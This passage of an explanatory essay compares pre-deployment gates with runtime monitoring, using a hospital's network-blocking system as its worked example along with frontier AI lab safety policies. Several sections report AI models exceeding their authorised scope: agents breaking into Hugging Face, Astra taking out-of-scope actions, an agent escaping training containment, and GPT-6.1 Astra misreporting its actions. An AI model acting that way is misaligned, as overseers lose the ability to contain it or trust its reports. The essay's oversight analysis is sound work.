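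Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began with a similar scheme in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds for the existing safeguards to suffice. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if it had put the stricter safeguards in place and run a follow-up assessment.

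Version 3.0, of February 2026, moved away from that approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies on a roadmap of planned safeguards and on Risk Reports, with provision for external review. The AI Safety Levels now appear in an appendix. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February, to develop an internal method for defeating the company's own chemical and biological safeguards by January 2027. The method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

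Critics think the new policy gives up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that people had relied on. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Flexibility has some value, since a rule written years ahead may require the wrong safeguards. But a fixed rule also lets outsiders know in advance when the company would have to stop, and if Calvin is right, they can no longer count on that.

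Applying a capability threshold is hard under either policy. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based partly on non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

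On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A document dated one day earlier said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A gate that assesses finished models one at a time has no obvious way to take account of a finding about where a whole research programme is heading.

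### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework in GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments.

The wording mattered because OpenAI acted on a possibility it had not yet confirmed. In terms of the hospital's choice, OpenAI counted doubtful evidence against the system. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training.

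In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the incident and the preliminary findings on Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, of its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI would hold its largest planned run until it had more evidence that the models behaved as intended. That run restarted on 28 August.

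OpenAI was also revising the gate itself, the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Accounts differed on who did the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI told Constantin that the team remained (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI published its finding in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model it had designated Critical in cybersecurity. The evidence came from several kinds of test:

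- On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have met those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
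- Experts set Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the host computer, and another that raised an ordinary user's privileges to full control of the machine.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards covered both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. To guard against misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and also used automatic classifiers and later detection of abuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on the classifiers and abuse detection to catch the rest.

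To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems, instead of solving the task, in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its public release and ranked the two models the other way round. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra identified an action as out of scope and took it anyway. AISI cautioned that Astra's awareness of the simulation might have affected its behaviour.

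The absence of OpenAI's standard safeguards in AISI's tests doesn't explain the reversal, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had also faced OpenAI's own test without cyber safeguards. More likely, the two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI had modelled its test on a failure it already knew about and had focused Astra's training on staying within scope, so the improvement may not have carried over to a different kind of attack. If so, the case for release depended more on the monitoring around the model than OpenAI's test alone would suggest.

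OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and chose a restricted release. It planned to make Astra generally available with extra checks. The advanced cybersecurity capabilities would go first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through an access programme. OpenAI accepted that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The hospital makes a similar trade-off when it blocks 19 harmless sessions a day.

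### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. In some tests, the model had not accurately disclosed its actions.

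The model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised actions. OpenAI had noticed the same tension in its long-running model, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted.

GPT-6 Astra reached the highest capability level, but OpenAI still put it on sale because it judged the model's safeguards adequate. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. If its deployment gate had covered only dangerous capabilities, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra too.

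Outsiders can check little of this. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify the evaluations. This makes it hard to tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set the passing threshold before it saw the results. The refusal may also be temporary, since in November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

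### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case includes the reasoning for approval, which a list of test scores leaves the decision-maker to work out.

For the hospital, the top claim might be that the blocking system is acceptably safe on the wards for the next six months. It would rest on narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

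- The system blocks at least 40 of 50 hostile sessions, as the provider's tests show.
- A wrong block on a ward device does not injure a patient before staff restore the connection, as drills with nurses and the analyst show.
- The threat model covers the attacks that the hospital is likely to face, as recent reports of attacks on hospitals show.

Setting out the argument this way shows that the provider's tests support the first claim but provide no evidence for the second. Leaders who saw only the test scores might have missed this gap.

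A safety claim must also specify the deployment context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that deployment varies in type and degree. A developer may publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or only let customers use the model through the developer's own servers. A safety case for server access would not justify publishing the weights, because the developer cannot monitor or recall them once others have copied them.

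Anthropic's reports already resemble safety cases. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the threat modelling is sufficient. A limitations section lists ways the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reviewer can dispute one claim and accept the rest, much as METR accepted that risk was low but doubted the judgement about the threshold.

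In September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the gate earlier, into training. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the halt, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

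*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with limits that block further training. To find gaps in the containment, they should use partly trained models to attack it. Monitoring should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm, and developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

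These guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still be unfit for release. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, alongside the reviews between its three stages. Its Safety Advisory Group may review those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both groups belong to the organisation that wants to release the model, which makes outside reviews like METR's more valuable.

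### What gates do well

Gates are good at finding faults that already exist. Testers can replay the same attack a hundred times, or connect the blocking system to pumps in a storeroom and provoke the worst errors without endangering a patient. If they find that the system mistakes irregular data from older dialysis machines for an attack, the provider can correct the fault once for every hospital. At runtime, an analyst would see the same fault as a series of separate blocks on a ward, each affecting a machine in use on a patient.

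Gates also let people refuse a system before it has harmed anyone, usually when refusal is least disruptive. Before approval, no ward relies on the blocking system and the hospital still has its old defences. A year later, staff may have forgotten how to work without it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a planned launch but did not have to take the model away from customers who depended on it.

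The leadership can also spend a week considering the dialysis fault and ask for another test. But the testers will find the fault only if they think to include an older dialysis machine in their tests.

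## Why approval cannot reveal later changes in the threat

The fault with the older dialysis machines already existed when the hospital's leadership met, so a more thorough test would have found it. But if intruders adopted a new method three months later, no amount of testing before the meeting could have revealed that change, because it had not yet happened.

### Two futures with the same evidence

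Let *t*₀ be the time of the decision, and let *E* be everything the leadership can know by then, including the test results, the provider's documents and reports of attacks on other hospitals. A deployment gate is a rule that takes *E* and returns a decision, *d*(*E*).

In a steady future, intruders go on using stolen passwords and infected attachments all year. In a changed future, they do the same until the third month and then start entering through the pump manufacturer's maintenance connection. The two futures are identical up to *t*₀, so *E* is the same in both, and so is the decision *d*(*E*). The leadership therefore either approves the system in both futures or refuses it in both. If it refuses because it fears the change, it goes without the system even if the change never comes.

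This holds however competent the leadership is and however many sessions the provider tested. Deciding by lot wouldn't help, since the odds would be the same in both futures. Extra evidence helps only if it already differs between the futures before *t*₀. For example, if criminals were already trading access to the maintenance connection and a security researcher had reported it, a leadership that read the report could have told the two futures apart. The argument therefore covers only changes that leave no trace anyone could collect in time.

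Approving the system may be right in both futures if it still stops some intruders after the change, so the argument does not prove that approval was a mistake. But in the changed future the hospital should also close the maintenance connection and search its pumps for intruders. In the steady future, it would lose remote repairs for no benefit by doing so. To choose well between these responses, the leadership needs evidence that arrives after *t*₀.

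### What can change after approval

Statisticians call it distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its tests. Several changes can cause it. The harm an error does can also change, even if the cases stay the same.

| What changes | In the hospital | Effect on the approved system |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | A new clinic's staff connect from home | More sessions are unlike those in the tests, so error rates may rise |
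| How common attacks are | 100 of the 1,000 daily sessions are hostile instead of 50 | The same share gets through, so twice as many intruders do |
| What a signal means | Sessions from the pump manufacturer once came from its technicians and now come from intruders | The scores stay low although the danger is high |
| Adversaries' methods and capability | Intruders use AI to vary an attack until it gets through | The share of attacks that the system catches falls |
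| The harm an error causes | Nurses begin to use networked pumps for a more dangerous drug | The number of errors stays the same, but a wrong block does more damage |

The mix of cases changed for Project Maven, a US military programme begun in 2017 that uses machine learning to find objects in drone footage. According to the US policy group ARI, Maven's vision component was first trained on images of the American campaign in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and Maven's users tried to follow the movement of refugees, the component turned out to be of little use, and satellite images of Ukraine had to be added to its training data. Even a perfect test result on the Afghan images would have provided no evidence of how the component would perform in Ukraine.

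Adversaries' methods are a cause of shift, whereas the first three rows of the table describe its statistical form. An attacker who gets better tools may attack more often, attack different devices, or hide in kinds of traffic that used to be harmless. Unlike a clinic's new staff, attackers also react to the system itself. ARI warns that a capable opponent can study a machine-learning system, learn how it fails and deliberately trigger that failure. It cites an experiment in which tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign.

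The hospital's approval bans software updates without notice, but the ban also gives attackers a fixed target to practise on.

Even a perfect record of the network may not show a change in harm. If a wrong block becomes twice as harmful, the ratio *r* of the harm of a missed attack to the harm of a wrong block falls from ten to five, and the hospital may need a higher threshold. The nurses and clinical engineers would know about the new drug, but the security staff would not, because they see only sessions and scores.

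### A calmer dashboard

Suppose the provider retrains the system before the leadership decides whether to approve it. The new version catches 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. This is better than in the earlier tests, when the system caught 40 of 50 hostile sessions and wrongly blocked 19 of 950 harmless ones. On an average day, the new version blocks 57 sessions, 47.5 of them hostile and 9.5 harmless, and misses 2.5 hostile ones.

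Attackers then change their method, and the catch rate falls to 40%. The number of hostile sessions stays at 50, and the system treats harmless traffic as before.

| Daily average | At approval | New attack method | Fewer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sessions | 50 | 50 | 20.7 |
| Hostile sessions blocked | 47.5 | 20 | 19.7 |
| Hostile sessions missed | 2.5 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
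| Total blocks | 57 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Misses rise twelvefold, but blocks fall by almost half, so a dashboard that counts blocks makes the situation look calmer. The analyst now gets a block about every 49 minutes instead of about every 25. Nurses phone as often as before because the system still cuts off the same number of harmless sessions. The 30 intruders who get through each day set off no alarm, because the system raises one only when it classes a session as hostile.

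In the last column, the system keeps its original error rates, but attackers lose interest in the hospital and hostile sessions fall from 50 a day to about 21. The system also makes 29.5 blocks in this case. The head of security therefore can't tell from the number of blocks whether the hospital has become safer or much less safe.

Checking every block by hand would barely help to tell the two cases apart, because 68% of the blocks are right after the change of method and 67% are right after the decline in attacks. The leadership's acceptance criterion, at least 40 hostile sessions blocked a day, would not help either, because the system fails it in both cases. The cases differ in how many of the 970 allowed sessions are hostile, which is about 30 after the change of method and about one after the decline in attacks. To notice this difference, someone has to examine sessions that nobody had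 a reason to suspect, or learn from outside the hospital that attackers have a new method.

### How fast a threat model ages

What attackers can do now depends partly on what AI systems can do for them, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried to measure how fast that changes. It gives AI models self-contained cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs, or would probably need, to complete it. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

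If that rate continued for a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. The estimate is fairly stable, because leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would mean growth by a factor of 7.6 to 5.3 over a year.

The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers have not published the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

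To combine the two estimates, suppose that the best closed model can complete one-hour tasks on the day the hospital approves its system, and that the doubling time and the gap stay constant after that.

| Length of task completed 80% of the time | Day of approval | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 1 hour | 5.9 hours |
| Best open-weight model | 21 to 33 minutes | 2.1 to 3.3 hours |

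A year after approval, anyone would be able to download a model that completes tasks two to three times as long as those the best closed model could complete at approval. If the threat model was based on the assumption that only a few expert groups carry out long, patient attacks, that assumption would by then be doubtful.

This illustrates pace and does not forecast attacks on hospitals. AISI says that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and a model that exploits an isolated weakness may still fail against a network that people are defending. But AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, so its results understate what the model can do with a higher limit.

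Newer results suggest that the February figure already understated the pace of improvement. Two models that AISI tested in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not determine whether they marked a new trend. They completed nearly all of its longest tasks, so the test suite could no longer measure them properly. A later version of Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI had tested first, so watching only for new product names would miss some improvements.

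On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

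Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attackers: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence authority, said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

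In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh says this progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to Engadget, the agency advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. If the hospital's staff had written their threat model in December 2025, it would have been outdated within a year by that standard, even if every sentence was accurate when they wrote it.

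How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is less certain than how fast the frontier is advancing. AISI warned that its measurement does not predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model announced in July, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. The hospital may therefore have longer to prepare than the table suggests, but its leadership could not know that when deciding whether to approve the system.

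### What happens to a certificate when the data shift

A statistical certificate is stronger evidence than a test score because it includes a guarantee about the error rate. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that act only when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain, for example by leaving a doubtful case to a person. With the paper's usual settings, a certificate guarantees that at least 90% of the system's actions are correct, and the procedure has at most a 10% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. The proof assumes that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the certification sample.

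To see what happens when that assumption fails, the researchers used models that sort requests to a digital assistant into categories. Requests that fit no category made up 6.25% of the pool from which the researchers drew the certification data. When they raised that share to 30%, the precision of the unchanged system (the share of its actions that were correct) fell to 75.3%.

The procedure could correct for this shift by reweighting the old sample if the researchers gave it the exact new proportions. Precision then rose to 93.5%, but the system acted on only 45.5% of requests. When the procedure had to estimate the proportions, precision was 86.7%, below the target, and the system acted on 68.7% of requests.

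In a second experiment, the researchers left the requests unchanged and turned some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors. It was as if the same requests now meant something different, as a session on the maintenance connection does once intruders use it. Comparing old requests with new ones could not detect the change, because the requests were the same. The researchers had to collect new correct answers and certify the system again. At a severity of 5%, this restored precision to 91.3%, but the system acted on only about half of the requests. At 10%, the system could not be certified in any repetition and abstained from every request.

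These shifts were artificial, so the figures do not show how common or severe such shifts are in practice. But they show that a valid certificate can stop describing a system accurately even when the mathematics is correct. Every repair also needed information from after the shift, either the new proportions or new correct answers, which nobody has at *t*₀.

Another weakness of such a certificate in the hospital is that it would not limit missed attacks, because it covers only cases in which the system acts. It would limit the share of blocks that are wrong. When the attackers changed their method, the share of correct blocks fell from 83% to 68%, but missed attacks rose twelvefold.

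The threat can also change again before a system has been recertified. Priye and colleagues calculate how many of the system's actions someone must check to have an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision. If the true error rate is 5%, certifying the whole system requires 179 checked actions. Certifying 50 groups separately, such as 50 types of medical device, requires 450 per group, or 22,500 in all. A system that acts 57 times a day, as the hospital's did at approval, would take about 395 days to produce that many. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the permitted 10%, each group requires 13,407 checked actions.

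### What blind-spot mass measures before use

People can estimate one kind of ignorance before they switch a system on. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) ask how much of a system's future work will consist of situations that its data hardly cover. They divide cases into states, each a combination of conditions. In the hospital, a state might be an infusion pump sending data to the pharmacy at night. The blind-spot mass at a support threshold τ is the total probability of the states that occur fewer than τ times in the sample.

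For τ = 1, this is the probability that the next case belongs to a state that the sample doesn't contain. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, now called Good-Turing estimation, that estimates this probability by dividing the number of states that occur exactly once by the size of the sample. If many states appear only once, the sample has probably missed many similar ones. Suppose the provider records 20,000 sessions at the hospital and finds 1,000 states that occur once. The estimate is 5%, so about 50 of the next day's 1,000 sessions should be of a kind that the provider has never recorded.

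Blind-spot mass also limits overall accuracy. If *B* is the blind-spot mass, then:

accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy on well-covered states + *B* × accuracy on blind states

If *B* is 5% and accuracy on blind states is 60%, a system would be right only 98% of the time even if it never made a mistake on familiar sessions. Recordings of rare sessions might raise that figure, but a better model of the familiar ones can't.

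Pal and colleagues found a blind-spot mass of about 95% at a support threshold of five, both for movement data from wrist-worn sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. The number depends heavily on how finely one divides the states, so the agreement is less striking than it looks. In another set of movement data, the measured mass grew as the researchers refined 14 states into 44 and then 78. For the admissions, they used the sample's own frequencies as probabilities, so 95% means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred fewer than five times. That isn't surprising in so small a sample, and it doesn't mean a model would fail on 95% of admissions.

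The measure is more useful for comparing states than as a single score. If it shows that the tests hardly covered dialysis machines at night, the leadership can ask for more recordings or leave those machines out of the approval.

The estimate of blind-spot mass cannot detect a later change in the threat, because it assumes that the sample comes from the distribution the system will meet in use. Pal and colleagues say that detecting a shift requires observations from deployment. If the pump manufacturer's technicians connect every day, their sessions would be one of the best-covered states in the sample. That state would still add nothing to the blind-spot mass after intruders took over the connection, even though the system would be wrong about it every time.

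### Stress tests, margins, forecasts and expiry dates

A defender of gates can reply that the leadership does not have to assume that the threat will stay the same. It can prepare for change in several ways, some of them very useful.

In a stress test, the provider's testers could imitate an intruder on the maintenance connection and find that the system misses most of the attacks. The hospital might then close the connection before approval, which is better than noticing the change later because it would protect the hospital in both futures. But if the manufacturer needs the connection to keep the pumps working, the hospital may leave it open. The leadership then knows what would happen if attackers switched to that route, but still has to find out whether they have. The stress test cannot settle this, because its result is part of *E*, which is the same in both futures.

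Testers can also check only for attacks they have thought of. Specialists designed Zero Energy to be hard to break into, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The models still found routes that nobody had planted, and the misconfigured router was a weakness AISI had not intended. A hospital with a smaller budget would probably overlook more.

A safety margin protects against changes that nobody has imagined, provided they are small. The leadership requires the system to stop at least 40 of 50 hostile sessions, and it stops 47.5 on average. If attackers move to a route on which the system catches nothing, seven of the 50 can do so before the average falls below 40. After 29 have moved, the system catches only about 20, which is the 40% in the hospital's changed future. A larger margin would delay the failure, but would require the leadership to reject more systems or accept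 more wrong blocks. Nobody at the hospital would see the margin shrinking, because the number of blocks would fall with it.

Forecasts let the leadership weigh the two futures by their probability. If security experts put the chance of a new attack method within a year at 30%, the leadership might reasonably restrict the system or pay for extra defences. But the experts would have given the same 30% in both futures. Even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that such changes occur in 30% of comparable cases, it does not indicate whether this hospital is among them.

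Forecasts can also be badly wrong about speed. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times in a year. Three months later, its estimate implied growth of 5.9 times in a year. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and that the models still exceeded them. AISI noticed its errors because it kept testing new models after each forecast.

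An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. Suppose the hospital's approval runs for 180 days and the attackers change their method on day 90. The system then misses 27.5 more hostile sessions a day, or 2,475 more by the time the approval expires. With a 30-day approval, it would miss at most 825 more before the next decision, even if the leadership knew nothing about the new method.

The outcome of a renewal depends on the evidence. If the provider reruns its original recordings through the system, the system will again catch 95% of the hostile sessions and block 1% of the harmless ones. The leadership would then renew the approval, and the misses would continue. To detect a change in the threat, the leadership needs recent sessions with reliable labels, including some that the system allowed, or current reports about attackers. Somebody has to collect these while the system is in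 use. This work gets closer to continuous monitoring as the approval period gets shorter.

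## Detecting change while the system runs

To learn whether attackers have changed their methods since the approval, the hospital's staff need evidence from while the blocking system is in use. They can look at the system's inputs and outputs, outcomes that people have checked, and reports from outside the system.

| Evidence | In the hospital | Changes it can show | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
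| Inputs | The number, timing and type of sessions | A new clinic, or a pump that sends data in a new pattern | Familiar-looking sessions that now come from intruders |
| Outputs | Blocks per day and the spread of scores | A rise or fall in what the system treats as hostile | Whether the blocks were right, and which low scores were wrong |
| Checked outcomes | Sessions that staff have investigated | Errors of either kind, whatever caused them | Small or very recent changes, and errors in cases nobody checks |
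| Outside reports | Threat intelligence, incident notices and calls from the wards | New methods before they reach the hospital, and changes in harm | Methods that nobody has discovered or reported |

### Inputs and outputs

Inputs are easy to monitor because the system already receives them. A program can store a sample of sessions from the time of approval and compare recent sessions with it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* surveys such methods for medical AI. Some reduce each scan to a short list of numbers and measure how far new scans lie from old ones. Others use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations from the expected value until the total crosses a limit. The chart can reveal a slight but lasting shift that a limit on each day's figure would miss.

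Input monitoring works well for detecting technical changes. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that a routine update to a hospital's records software can redefine a variable, so that a model receives different information under the same name. An update to a pump's software could similarly change the information the blocking system receives, and comparing sessions from before and after the update would probably show the difference. But input monitoring would also raise an alarm when a harmless new clinic opened, and it might miss intruders who used the maintenance connection at the technicians' usual hours.

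Outputs are just as easy to monitor. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored programs that score how harmful a text is before a language model answers it. The monitor compared the latest scores with a fixed set of earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, it detected 86.8% of the changes. With a window of 100 scores, it needed about 40 new inputs on average to detect a change. Leong cautions that most of the shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the result measures how well the monitor detects a changed mix of scores and does not show that it can detect a loss of accuracy.

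The new attack method at the hospital would be much harder to detect this way. It moves 27.5 of the 1,000 daily sessions from above the blocking threshold to below it, which creates a gap of 2.75 percentage points at the threshold. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 12 points between two samples of 100 sessions. With several thousand sessions in each sample, the monitor could detect the change, but a decline in attacks that halved the number of blocks would create the same gap.

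### Checked outcomes and outside reports

People can measure errors directly only by investigating cases and labelling each one, here as "hostile" or "harmless". The cases they choose determine which errors they can find. If the hospital's staff check only blocked sessions, they will find harmless sessions that the system blocked, but they won't find any intruders it let through.

Radiology faces the same problem when an AI tool reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. There is no second reading to compare with the tool's report, so the usual audits of disagreements between readers are impossible. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the tool called normal.

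Labels can also arrive late. According to *Validation is not enough*, hospitals typically need days to weeks to establish which patients had sepsis, because they depend on diagnosis codes or a review of the records. Transfers to intensive care are known within hours or days, but a hospital's transfer policy affects them, so a change in that policy could look like a change in the patients. While staff wait for labels, they can watch for missing or delayed data and unusual alert rates, and use the logs to check how quickly clinicians respond to each alert.

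Outside reports can warn the hospital about a new method before attackers use it there. Government agencies, security companies and other victims share information about attackers and their methods, known as threat intelligence. The NCSC's advice to treat cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated is a broad example. A notice from the pump manufacturer that someone had stolen its technicians' passwords would be far more specific. Ward staff can also report changes in how much harm an attack could do, such as the use of pumps for a more dangerous drug.

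However, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. According to the paper on chest X-rays, adverse-event reporting is insufficient by itself because people typically report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell clinicians that their concerns have been noted.

### The Michigan sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from an AI warning system, the Epic Sepsis Model, after the hospital's patients changed. The model, already widely used in the United States, scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next six hours. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that Michigan's threshold for an alert was a score of 6. By the time of the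 pause, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were complaining of too many alerts.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals in four health systems. They compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case:

| Week, counted from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
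|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the first week, the share of patients with an alert was already rising, but the total number of alerts fell slightly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients. Anyone watching only the total would have seen nothing unusual. By the third week, total alerts were up 43% although the number of patients was down 35%.

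The original publications differ on what the extra alerts meant. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious. They say the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model had learned from earlier patients. Wong and colleagues say only that such a change could have caused the extra alerts. They note that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which would also produce more alerts. They did not evaluate the model's accuracy. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of both publications, gave Piatek the same two possible explanations.

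So the case is good evidence that people on the wards can notice a change quickly, but it does not show how many of the alerts were wrong. The hospital had reason to pause them either way, because even correct alerts are of little use if there are more than staff can answer.

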